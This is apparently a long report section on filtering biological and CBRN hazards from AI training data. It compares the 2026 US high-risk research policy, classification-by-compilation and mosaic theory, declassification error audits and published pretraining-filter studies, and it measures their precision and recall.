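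The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to revise or replace it. By then research institutions had prepared plans to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics said that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the halted antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen, which would make those projects false positives.

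The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It explicitly abandons the list-based approach for one based on risk. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the new test as centred on the potential consequences of the research.

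Researchers must now assess their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. Those who think their work might qualify prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits with an institutional committee, which must have at least five members with relevant expertise. If a funder is considering the proposal, the researchers add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single independent national body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies can give reviewers information about possible attackers that scientists would not otherwise have.

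The government will not fund research that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven listed outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. If the research only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome, the government may fund it after review. The policy defines "potential" as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is clearer than the old wording, "reasonably anticipated", but it still doesn't quantify the likelihood or specify which experts to ask.

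In the Huxiu article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage research on infectious disease generally. A list of organisms would have been more predictable, but it would miss a dangerous experiment on an organism nobody had thought to include.

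The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including model development, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. It merely suggests that journals consider stricter review of worrying manuscripts, so it adds little control over which papers end up on the web and then in a training corpus.

As of late 2026, the policy has formally replaced its predecessors, but the procedures for applying it may still be incomplete. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still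 advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

### What a filter could borrow

The middle category is probably the most useful feature for a filter. The 2026 policy sends only uncertain cases to the national body. A developer could likewise keep clearly harmless documents, remove clearly hazardous ones and inspect only those in between more closely. The filter by O'Brien and colleagues already does something similar by passing only documents with suspect terms to a classifier.

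Written reasons would also help, though for each kind of document rather than each individual one. If a developer records why it removes, say, detailed laboratory methods but keeps histories of arms control, outsiders can dispute the rule and the next team can apply it consistently. The policy also allows the national body to audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work was not a concern. The equivalent for a filter would be to have experts read a random sample of the documents it kept, which is the only direct way to estimate how many hazardous ones it missed.

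Appeals are harder to reproduce in a data filter. The NSABB changed its mind within about three months, after the researchers revised their papers and others argued for the benefits. Scientists normally won't know that a filter has discarded their article, so they can't object or offer a safer version. The policy also requires researchers to stop and notify the authorities if "the research or context changes" in a way that raises the risk. A developer can revise a filter before the next training run, but models already trained will keep what they learned.

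The rest of the process, such as 90 days of expert attention per document, is impossible at the scale of training data. Even at one minute per document, one person would need more than 8,000 working years to read a billion of them. But a mistake on a single document matters less for a filter than for a journal. Wrongly rejecting a paper may waste years of its authors' work, while wrongly filtering it out removes one source from one model's training data. Developers can therefore tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable at a journal, provided the errors don't all fall on the same subject.

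Experts can still label the examples that a developer uses to train and test a classifier. The label for a paper like Fouchier's would depend on who was on the panel. The classifier would then apply that panel's view to every similar document in the corpus, and its output would not show that six members had disagreed.

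## When harmless items become sensitive together

The milk-supply paper alarmed officials because of the information it combined. This problem is common enough in government secrecy that there is a written rule for it. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs how American agencies classify national security information, which means restricting it to people with a clearance. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets two conditions. The Trump and Biden administrations both kept the order, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act.

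### The two conditions

The association must first qualify for classification in its own right. An official with classification authority must make that decision. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about whether secrecy is needed, the information stays unclassified.

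The individual items must also not already reveal the association. In an invented example, one unclassified list names the staff of a radar project and another records staff travel by date and town. Together they reveal the secret location where the project tests its equipment, so officials could classify a file containing both lists. If the travel list also recorded the project, it would reveal the location on its own, and officials would have to classify the list itself.

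So officials can classify a file only if someone could draw a particular conclusion from it, not just because it is large or convenient. But the order does not specify how skilled that person is, and a specialist might guess the test site from the travel list alone. The two lists in the example also stay unclassified, so anyone who obtains both can rebuild the file.

Growing stores of data have made the rule more relevant. In July 2008 the Navy issued a dozen instructions telling its classifiers to consider compilations because of the volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported this, called the practice disputed and open to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification. Marion Royal, program director of Data.gov, admitted that nobody had considered the issue when the government opened the site for public datasets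 in May 2009. He spoke at a conference covered in GCN's *Worried about security?* (2014), where he also warned that people can combine unclassified datasets in unforeseen ways.

### Adding substance and saving effort

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site, thought that most compilations of unclassified items should stay unclassified. In his 1991 report, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, he defined a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing material, gathered from many sources into one document. He later turned the report into a chapter with the same title, which has more examples and court cases.

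Some compilations only save effort. The compiler gathers and arranges facts without adding any, so a clerk could do the work. Quist's examples include a map of land ownership drawn from public records and a table of road distances between cities. Other compilations add the compiler's expert judgement, which is information that none of the sources contained. The editors of a chemistry handbook pick out the reliable measurements from a much larger number, and experts writing a review article comment on which results to trust.

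Quist accepted that officials may classify a compilation that adds information if the addition is secret, or becomes secret when combined with the rest. He argued that they should not classify a compilation that only saves readers the effort of gathering the items. His main reason was the "keystone principle", a Department of Energy rule that nobody may divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. Under this rule, at least one key part must be classified, so that the other parts can't reveal the secret. If unclassified items do reveal a secret together, someone has mislabelled one of them, and the remedy is to classify that item.

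Quist's rule applies less neatly when no single item is more revealing than the others. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, discussed production and shipping records that each showed a trivial quantity but together showed a significant total. It advised classifying enough of these records that nobody could collect a revealing number of the rest. This follows the rule, but it restricts many records that are no different from the ones left open.

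Quist also argued that disclosing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so disclosing any number of them does none, just as zeros add up to zero. But this assumes that damage accumulates item by item, and the shipping records show that it may not. Quist could reply that a record that contributes to a damaging total was never harmless. That would preserve his rule, but each item's label would then depend on every other document in circulation. Quist did want officials to label items this way. In the chapter he tells them to assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all the related information already released.

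Quist considered an exception for compilations that take a great deal of work. Governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could produce for itself, because secrecy forces the adversary to spend resources. During the Manhattan Project, officials deciding what to declassify used 15 person-years of effort as a guideline. A list that took as long to assemble might seem to deserve the same protection. Quist rejected the exception because clerical work, unlike scientific work, does not need expertise, and because copyright and trade-secret law mostly give no credit for the labour of collecting. The legal comparison is weak support because those laws determine what a business can stop competitors from copying. A government may want only to slow an adversary down, and having to repeat tedious clerical work can slow it too.

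### Why classification experts disagree

The Defense Department took a looser view than Quist. Its 1982 regulation allowed officials, in unusual circumstances, to classify a combination of unclassified items that provided an "added factor". Quist thought the disagreement was partly about words. Specialists agree that an ordinary component can become sensitive once someone links it to a secret project, but Quist called this classification by association and treated it as a separate subject. The 2009 order, written after his analysis, partly fits his view because it requires an association. But it also lets officials classify the collection while leaving every item in it unclassified, which he considered a mistake.

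People also disagree about how complete a collection must be before it becomes classified. Some guides for communications-security materials treated single inventory reports as unclassified but a "substantially complete" inventory as classified. Quist asked whether that meant 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. He also cited a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is then unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, would be classified.

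Quist suspected that the Defense Department's procedure caused some of the problem. Its staff marked each paragraph of a document separately, so they could overlook what neighbouring paragraphs revealed together. They might then need a theory of compilations to correct their mistakes. He conceded that this was an oversimplification, but a filter that scores documents separately is prone to the same oversight.

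### Unclassified titles of secret projects

The best-documented example is the Defense Department's Technical Abstract Bulletins, whose indexes listed the titles of research reports. Some of the reports were secret, but their titles were not. The department issued the indexes as unclassified for several years, then began to classify them because it believed that the titles together revealed the directions and trends of military research.

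Quist objected that an adversary who can obtain the titles can make the same list. If the trends needed protection, the department should have classified the titles that revealed them. Classifying only the list costs money without keeping the trends secret, and officials lose credibility when they try to protect something they obviously can't.

The courts did not settle the question. In 1976 a federal judge ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries in the index, but did not rule on whether the department had properly classified the index as a whole. In 1987 an appeals court accepted the compilation argument for the bulletins, but sent the case back for further findings, including whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue that public libraries held. By the time the case returned to the lower court, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication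 that left out some information.

A dispute over the Army's combat readiness ratings tested the objection more directly. A newspaper reporter asked for the ratings of all 168 major combat units when an Army regulation described a single unit's rating as unclassified. The trial judge reasoned that different people could each request one unit's rating. The Army answered that it would have spotted such an attempt very early and refused the requests. In 1982 an appeals court sided with the Army, relying heavily on generals' statements that the ratings had always been secret.

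### When assembly becomes cheap

The Army relied on people having to request each item, which gave it a chance to notice them. No agency has that chance when the items are already on public websites, though the labour of collecting them may still be an obstacle. As with export controls, the futility argument is strong for a foreign intelligence service, which has enough staff to do the work, and weaker for an individual, who might not know which items belong together.

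Easy assembly strengthens Quist's objection, because hiding a compilation achieves little if a program can rebuild it in minutes. Easy assembly also makes it harder to call the separate items harmless. Quist told officials to imagine a reader who knows the field and everything already released about it. Few people fit that description, but a capable language model trained on much of the public web comes closer. These points are inferences from his reasoning, not measurements of what any model can do.

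Quist's distinction between the two kinds of compilation also becomes less useful. A model that picks out the relevant facts, discards the unreliable ones and explains how the others fit together does more than save clerical work, as a program that sorts titles by date does. It does what Quist expected of an expert, so the result would count as a compilation with added substance, even though every fact in it was public.

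### The magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1979, a court faced a compilation of this kind, assembled by the freelance journalist Howard Morland. That February, the American magazine The Progressive sent the Department of Energy a draft of his article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the article's accuracy. The magazine maintained that everything in the article was already public. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

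The Atomic Energy Act made the suit possible. It defines Restricted Data as all data on certain nuclear subjects, including the design of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. Unlike the executive orders on classification, the Act does not expressly require the government to own or control the information, so officials could apply it to a private citizen's article.

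The trial judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) records two government arguments about a magazine article. The first was that the article contained a core of previously unpublished information. The second was that the government could censor even public information if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Under the second argument, showing that each fact had already appeared somewhere would not help the magazine, because the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time.

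Judge Warren accepted the first argument. After reading statements from experts on both sides, he found concepts in the article that he did not find in the public realm. He also gave some weight to the second. Even if part of the material was public, Morland had needed expertise to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make educated guesses, so in Quist's terms the article added substance.

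Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb took a large industrial base and a group of resourceful scientists. He worried that it might help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and work faster, so he was in effect estimating uplift for a government. Only five countries had the bomb, which he took as a sign that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed.

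He then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that. Wrongly allowing it could help bring about nuclear annihilation, which would be irreversible. This "disparity of risk" helped to decide the case. The comparison depends much more on how bad the worst outcome is than on how likely one article is to cause it, so it would favour secrecy for a wide range of writing about such weapons.

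Before ruling, Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators. The magazine's editors refused because they would not compromise their right to publish, according to a news report from the time, Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Warren then barred publication of the Restricted Data until the case was finally decided. He had decided against appointing expert advisers to the court because they would only add to the opinions on each side. He remarked that many wise, intelligent and patriotic people could hold opposite views on the matter.

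According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the court never made a final determination, because the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979. The case left open whether the government may suppress a new arrangement of wholly public facts. Warren's preliminary ruling does not answer the question, because he believed some of the material was new. The outcome does support Quist's practical point, since an order against one magazine did not stop others from publishing.

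### Mosaic theory and its critics

Lawyers call the idea behind these disputes the mosaic theory. American agencies rely on it mainly to resist requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records but exempts some, including properly classified ones. In 1980 a federal appeals court compared a piece of intelligence to a jigsaw piece that can help someone place the others, even if it is not obviously important itself. Two years later the FBI's director, William Webster, wrote an article on how requesters might learn about sources or investigations by combining innocuous released records with records released at another time, or with what they already knew. In it he described a test called Operation Mosaic. The D.C. Circuit recounts this history in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, its 2019 ruling on a researcher's attempt to get the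 FBI's files about the test.

The theory can cover material that is already public. In 2017 a court let the Justice Department withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal texts. The court found it reasonable to think the printouts could reveal national security information "not evident from looking at the documents in isolation", as quoted in the Department of Justice's guide. The sensitive part was presumably the selection, which could show what the government's lawyers had been researching. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) describes another case, in which a court accepted the CIA's refusal to release budget figures because, combined with what was already public, they would give adversaries "too much trend information". The Defense Department had reasoned similarly about its project titles.

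David Pozen examined the theory in a 2005 Yale Law Journal article, written when he was a law student. He considered it essentially valid but thought agencies applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse and overbreadth, according to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. When an agency argues that a dull record might complete a picture for an adversary, the requester can't refute this without knowing what the adversary has, and the agency may be unable to name the other pieces without giving them away. Courts ask only for a reasonable expectation of harm, and accept that any account of it will be partly speculative. Almost any record could be a piece of some picture, so the argument could justify withholding almost anything.

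Pozen wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely, not to reject them all. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly treats it as uncontroversial that insignificant information can become significant in combination. But agencies usually use the theory to argue for doing something, and that argument needs more support than the fact provides. Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, adds that the government uses the idea both to keep information from the public and to justify collecting more of its own.

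Courts can closely scrutinize claims that harmless records become sensitive when combined. The FBI had a policy of withholding every "search slip" it had created in the past 25 years while answering requests for investigative files. These slips record how its staff looked for the files. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that blanket policy in *Shapiro v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*. In 2017 the same court let the FBI withhold particular slips because they were part of a "complex mosaic" relating to ongoing operations, according to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017). Lawfare explains that the FBI may make such claims only case by case. The agency won when it connected the records to specific operations instead of relying on the general possibility that someone might combine them.

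### A corpus as a compilation

None of these officials or judges was writing about training data, so applying their reasoning to filtering is an inference. A document filter is applied to each document separately, but a training corpus is a compilation, and a model trained on it makes the documents' contents easier to combine. Experiments have to establish how far models combine scattered facts. Database designers have long studied a related inference problem.

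Quist found a similar gap when he considered collections of already classified documents. He thought that, in theory, 100 different Confidential items might together do as much damage as one Secret item, so the collection should be Secret. But an employee cleared only for Confidential material could receive one report with 60 items and another with 50, each within the limit, and end up with more than 100. Quist concluded that such difficulties probably ruled out using the principle. A filter's threshold has the same weakness, since it limits what each document contributes but not what the model accumulates from all of them.

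There are too many combinations of documents to check directly. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs and more than 10^17 groups of three, and a dangerous conclusion might need more than three sources. The keystone principle is to find the piece that a conclusion depends on and remove only that. It works best for an agency that knows its own secrets and controls the copies. A developer working with public text may not know which conclusions are dangerous or how many other pages supply the same piece. When the pieces are interchangeable, as the shipping records were, removing any one of them doesn't block the conclusion.

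The developer could instead remove everything that might contribute to a dangerous conclusion, but it is unclear where the removals would end. A specialist paper might contribute, and so might the textbook needed to understand the paper and the introductory course needed to understand the textbook. The same argument supports each removal, as with the lists of missile silos. Where secrecy law avoids this problem, it does so by requiring officials to identify a specific association and describe the damage it would cause. A developer could adopt that requirement before removing documents that look harmless, but would then miss any dangerous combination that nobody had thought of.

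## How often human reviewers make mistakes

A filter that judges documents one at a time still depends on the people who label its examples, so their error rate matters. American declassification officials have sorted sensitive records from harmless ones on a very large scale, and auditors have checked some of their work.

### Records pulled back from the National Archives

Starting in 1999, agencies took at least 25,315 records off the open shelves of the US National Archives, in ten separate efforts, because they believed earlier reviewers had released them by mistake. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, reported these figures in its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). It sampled 1,353 records from five of the efforts.

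The auditors called a withdrawal proper if at least some of the record clearly met the standards for secrecy in the executive order then in force. They called it questionable if the agency's guide was too vague, if reviewers had treated similar information differently elsewhere, or if the case needed more research. They called it clearly wrong if nothing in the record met the standards, or if the agency had broken the rules on making a released record secret again. Of the sampled withdrawals, 64% were proper, 12% were questionable and 24% were clearly wrong. The reviewers' precision, meaning the share of withdrawals that were correct, was therefore between 64% and 76%, depending on how many of the questionable withdrawals are counted as correct.

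The results varied widely between efforts:

| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Proper | Questionable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA (State Department intelligence files) | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Archives staff (Kennedy Library) | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA (records a researcher had put online) | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
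| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The auditors counted all 134 of the emergency agency's withdrawals as wrong on procedural grounds alone, because the agency had properly released the records in the 1990s and the rules did not then allow anyone to reclassify them. Without those records, the share that was clearly wrong falls to about 15%. The sample also over-represents the CIA and under-represents the Air Force, which made 70% of all the withdrawals but supplied only 30% of the sample. Weighting the five results by the number of records withdrawn gives about 12% clearly wrong and 17% questionable.

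*Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) treated the audit as a snapshot of classification throughout the government, but differences between agencies make it hard to generalise from the 24% figure. The auditors were also short of time, and when they couldn't find a box they wanted, they sometimes took the next relevant one on the shelf.

Some of the CIA's false positives were deliberate, because it withdrew unclassified records to obscure which of the other withdrawn records it was trying to protect. Many of its proper withdrawals protected very little. About 45% of those from the online collection qualified only because a CIA official's name was on the list of people who had received a copy.

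The Kennedy Library result shows how much the measured error rate depends on the auditors' standard. The auditors approved 98% of the withdrawals they sampled there. But the library's staff had referred one batch of 612 records to the agencies responsible for the information. By the time of the audit, the agencies had ruled on 269 of them and found that 156 (58%) were unclassified or suitable for release in full. The auditors had used the guidance the library's staff had when they withdrew the records, which may explain the difference.

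The audit also found that earlier reviewers had let classified information through in most of the sampled records, often because they failed to recognise another agency's secrets. The auditors sampled only withdrawn records, so they could not estimate how many secrets remained in records still open to the public.

### Nuclear information in released files

In the late 1990s, amid allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage, Congress passed the Kyl and Lott amendments. These required the Energy Department to search other agencies' declassified files for nuclear weapons information, including files already open to the public, and to report what it found. Its reviewers looked for Restricted Data, such as weapon designs, and for "Formerly Restricted Data". The second category is still secret despite its name and covers the military use of nuclear weapons, including where they were stored.

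By October 2006 the department had reviewed or sampled 205,253,780 pages and found 7,416 that should not have been public, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Minutes 10/13/06* (2006). That is about one page in 28,000, or 0.0036%. (The minutes print a percentage a hundred times smaller, apparently because someone forgot to convert the proportion.)

Nobody read most of those pages. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) puts an experienced declassifier's pace at about 200 pages a day, so reading them all would have taken one person more than a million working days. According to *Results of DoE reviews at NARA* (2001), a mailing-list summary of a Washington Post article, the department had instead sampled about 200 million pages, looked more closely at about 107 million, and set aside about 30 million for page-by-page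 review.

According to the Information Security Oversight Office, more than 35 million pages had been re-reviewed by April 2006. If people examined only those pages, the rate was closer to one in 4,700. Both rates are very low, but in a collection this large they still mean thousands of pages, and the reviewers may have missed others in the boxes they only sampled.

The rate of missed classified pages also varied between batches. FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) reported nine pages in more than 2.5 million, the lowest rate up to then. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) reported 736 pages in about 465,000 in the next batch that year, a rate more than 400 times as high. Another Department of Energy report lists 1,193 pages in about four million. The misses evidently clustered in particular files, so a random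 check of a few thousand pages could easily have found none. A filter's misses might cluster too.

These rates describe the pages that earlier reviewers let through. Calculating recall would also require the number of nuclear secrets those reviewers correctly withheld. The rates also leave out mistakes that someone caught before release. In a letter to Senator John Warner, the Department of Energy said its staff had stopped about 2,250 documents that other agencies had improperly declassified and were about to release. For comparison, the department had withdrawn 2,882 documents from public files by October 2006.

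Those 2,882 documents contained 91,344 pages, so withdrawing them to protect 7,416 sensitive pages also removed about 84,000 unclassified ones. A training-data filter that discards whole documents has the same side effect. The search cost nearly $22 million, or about $3,300 for each page found, according to *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006), a collection of documents from the National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government records.

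It is unclear how much danger the search averted. About 63% of the pages held Formerly Restricted Data, much of it about the locations of long-closed weapons depots. Most of those locations were widely known. An Energy Department official told the board that some of the Restricted Data was extremely sensitive, but that nobody had quantified the risks and benefits of removing the documents. The total of 7,416 therefore includes both weapon-design information and the sites of old depots, which were also legally secret but would be less useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

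The department's own reviewers also decided what counted as a mistake, and the detailed results stayed classified, so outsiders could not check them. The National Security Archive later reported that the process had delayed some documents for 20 years before the government released them in full, which means they either had never needed protection or no longer needed it.

### Why reviewers lean towards secrecy

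Burr gives examples of reviewers disagreeing about the same document. One is a 1964 memorandum on nuclear forces by Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, which officials released in 1999 and again in 2006. The two versions differ on at least 19 pages. In 2006 the reviewers blacked out numbers of missiles and bombers, although successive defence secretaries had published such figures in the 1960s and 1970s.

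Pentagon reviewers also blacked out charts in a history of missile defence, even though they were marked "unclassified". The compilers had copied the charts from a public 1971 report to Congress, and the Pentagon restored them on appeal in September 2006. Burr suspects that the reviewers did not know where the charts came from, but doubts that knowing would have changed their decision. A filter that scores only text would have no information about the charts' origin. Burr chose these cases to criticise the reviewers, so they are evidence that such mistakes happen, but not of how often.

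Burr expects the problem to last as long as reviewers face no penalty for needless secrecy, while disclosure can be a crime. The Kyl-Lott process had a similar imbalance. The law focused on preventing releases, and the Energy Department had to tell Congress about every batch of nuclear secrets that earlier reviewers had missed. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, whom Burr quotes, complained that Congress had acted "without looking at how much nonsense is classified". The archives auditors saw that agencies tended to ask whether they could keep a record secret and seldom considered whether they should.

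According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, the government spent an estimated $8.8 billion on its classification system in 2009, not counting the main intelligence agencies, and only about 0.5% of that went to declassifying information. The following year, Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required each agency's inspector general to assess whether the agency was following classification policy.

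AI developers probably face a similar imbalance. A dangerous answer from a model would attract far more attention than a gap in its knowledge of virology, so both the people who write labelling instructions and those who follow them have reason to mark doubtful documents as hazardous.

### A classifier trained on diplomatic cables

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) tested whether a program could learn officials' classification decisions from past examples. They used 981,083 declassified State Department cables from the 1970s. The officials who drafted the cables had marked each one "unclassified", "limited official use", "confidential" or "secret", and the researchers treated those marks as the right answers. The program counted the words in each cable, used details such as the sender, recipient and subject, and combined the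 votes of seven standard algorithms. The researchers tested it on cables they had left out of its training.

When the program separated restricted cables from unclassified ones, its recall was 90% and its precision was 89%. The researchers describe this as fewer than 11% false positives, meaning that about 11% of the cables it flagged were unclassified. The program wrongly flagged 19% of all unclassified cables. More than 60% of the cables had some restriction, so high precision was much easier to achieve than it would be in a web corpus, where hazardous documents are rare.

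When the program had to pick out only the secret cables, it missed more than a third of them (recall was 62%). Its accuracy was highest on this task, at 96.6%, but only about 6% of the cables were secret, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right almost 94% of the time.

Accuracy rose from 87% to 93% when the researchers dropped the "limited official use" cables and separated unclassified cables from confidential and secret ones. They attribute the lower accuracy to the "limited official use" label, which had no proper definition, unlike "confidential" and "secret". That is plausible, but vague labelling may not explain all of the improvement, because removing the middle of any scale makes the two ends easier to tell apart.

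Some of the program's apparent errors were human errors. Among the unclassified cables that it rated most likely to be classified, Souza and colleagues found hundreds that were mislabeled in the database. One cable, about Japanese sensitivity over American inspection of nuclear facilities, was originally confidential, according to its text. Officials had also received some cables as secret and sent them on as unclassified. Other cables had been unclassified all along, but experts with security clearances thought they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One of these reported what a confidential informant had said about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

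Missing context probably explains other errors. One secret cable contains little more than an embassy's booking of a week's hotel stay in Egypt for two men. The researchers point out that a dull travel reservation can be sensitive if the traveller is on a sensitive mission, which the text may not reveal. Such a cable would also be a poor guide to what is dangerous in a training corpus, since the booking would teach a model nothing about making a weapon.

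The researchers note that the consistency of human labels limits how accurate a program trained on them can be. But they did not measure how consistent the officials were, so nobody can say how much of the error came from careless labelling, missing context or a simple method. The researchers also had no text for cables that the government still withheld, and the text of secret cables was more than three times as likely to have gone missing as that of cables marked unclassified or for limited official use.

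Souza and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment, in 75 years of official secrecy, on how much officials agree about what to classify. The closest was the later review of Hillary Clinton's emails as Secretary of State, in which officials judged 6.9% of the emails they examined to be classified. Nobody compared these emails with the messages that she and her staff had correctly kept on a secure system or had classified needlessly, so the review could not establish precision or recall.

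The researchers called for double-blind tests of how consistently people classify and declassify. Before training a filter, a developer could run a small test of this kind by giving the same documents to several experts who cannot see one another's labels.

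## How classifiers select text for removal

Developers train and test their filters on labelled examples, but experts often label only a small part of them. Language models supply many of the labels and sometimes write the test documents too.

### A word list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had to sort about 410 million web documents before pretraining. They started with a word list because looking up words doesn't require expensive AI chips.

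The list came from the scientific papers behind the biology part of WMDP. WMDP's creators had sorted them into 24,453 papers that border on dangerous work and 66,360 on general biology. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the bordering papers. They then used Llama to classify whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Many of these are still everyday vocabulary for a biologist. A random sample includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

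A document needs at least two listed terms to be flagged. By this test, 91.58% of the pretraining documents passed without further inspection.

The second stage is a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of which were examples of what to remove. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in other forms, so the researchers had a model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

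They trained models on several versions of the filtered data. The versions differ in how they treat the main pretraining data and the "annealing" data, a smaller final portion with more scientific text:

| Version | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: word list only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: word list for pretraining, both stages for annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
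| Extra weak: both stages throughout, with a much higher threshold | 0.94% | 2.02% |

In the weak version, the researchers replaced the documents they removed with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on a normal amount of science.

Using both stages throughout took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and using the classifier only on the annealing data took 0.61%. Generating the rewritten examples accounted for about half of the 0.83%, and scoring the corpus for less than a third. The percentage should fall for bigger models, because the computation needed for scoring depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model being trained.

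### How accurate the word list was

In tests, the word list flagged about 98% of the documents it should have, but the test documents were not independent of the list. The scientific papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the list's terms. The list had already flagged all the web documents, so the test could not reveal any hazardous web pages that the list had missed.

Precision was 58% on the papers and their rewritten versions, and 44% once the web documents were included. Even 44% is probably far too high for the web, where a much smaller share of documents should be removed than the third or more in the test set. The published counts allow a rough correction. Llama labelled about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged and marked only about 11% for removal, even though it was instructed to include borderline cases. If those documents were typical, nearly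 nine in ten of the pretraining documents that the strong filter removed, or about 30 million, were false positives by Llama's standard.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They acknowledge that the filters "likely have high false-positive rates". Random samples of what the weak filter removed from the annealing data support this. They include a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting code from being copied. The samples also include biology papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease.

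The researchers infer from the trained models' poor WMDP scores that recall was high enough. The scores are reasonable evidence about the subjects WMDP covers, but they can't show what the filter missed in other subjects.

### Six scoring methods at Anthropic

A word list is cheap and crude, and a large language model is expensive and presumably a better reader. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six methods across this range for finding text about CBRN weapons:

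| Method | Source of the score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity match | How densely the text mentions names from a list | Lowest |
| FastText | Which words and word pairs it contains | Very low |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | A large model given written rules about harmful content | High |
| Prompted classifier, second version | The same model with rules about another aspect of CBRN | High |
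| Holdout loss | How much better a specialised model predicts the text than an ordinary one | High |

Holdout loss, unlike the other methods, compares how well two models predict a document. The researchers specialised one model on harmful CBRN text and left the other unchanged. If the specialised model predicts a new document much better than the unchanged one does, the document probably resembles the harmful text.

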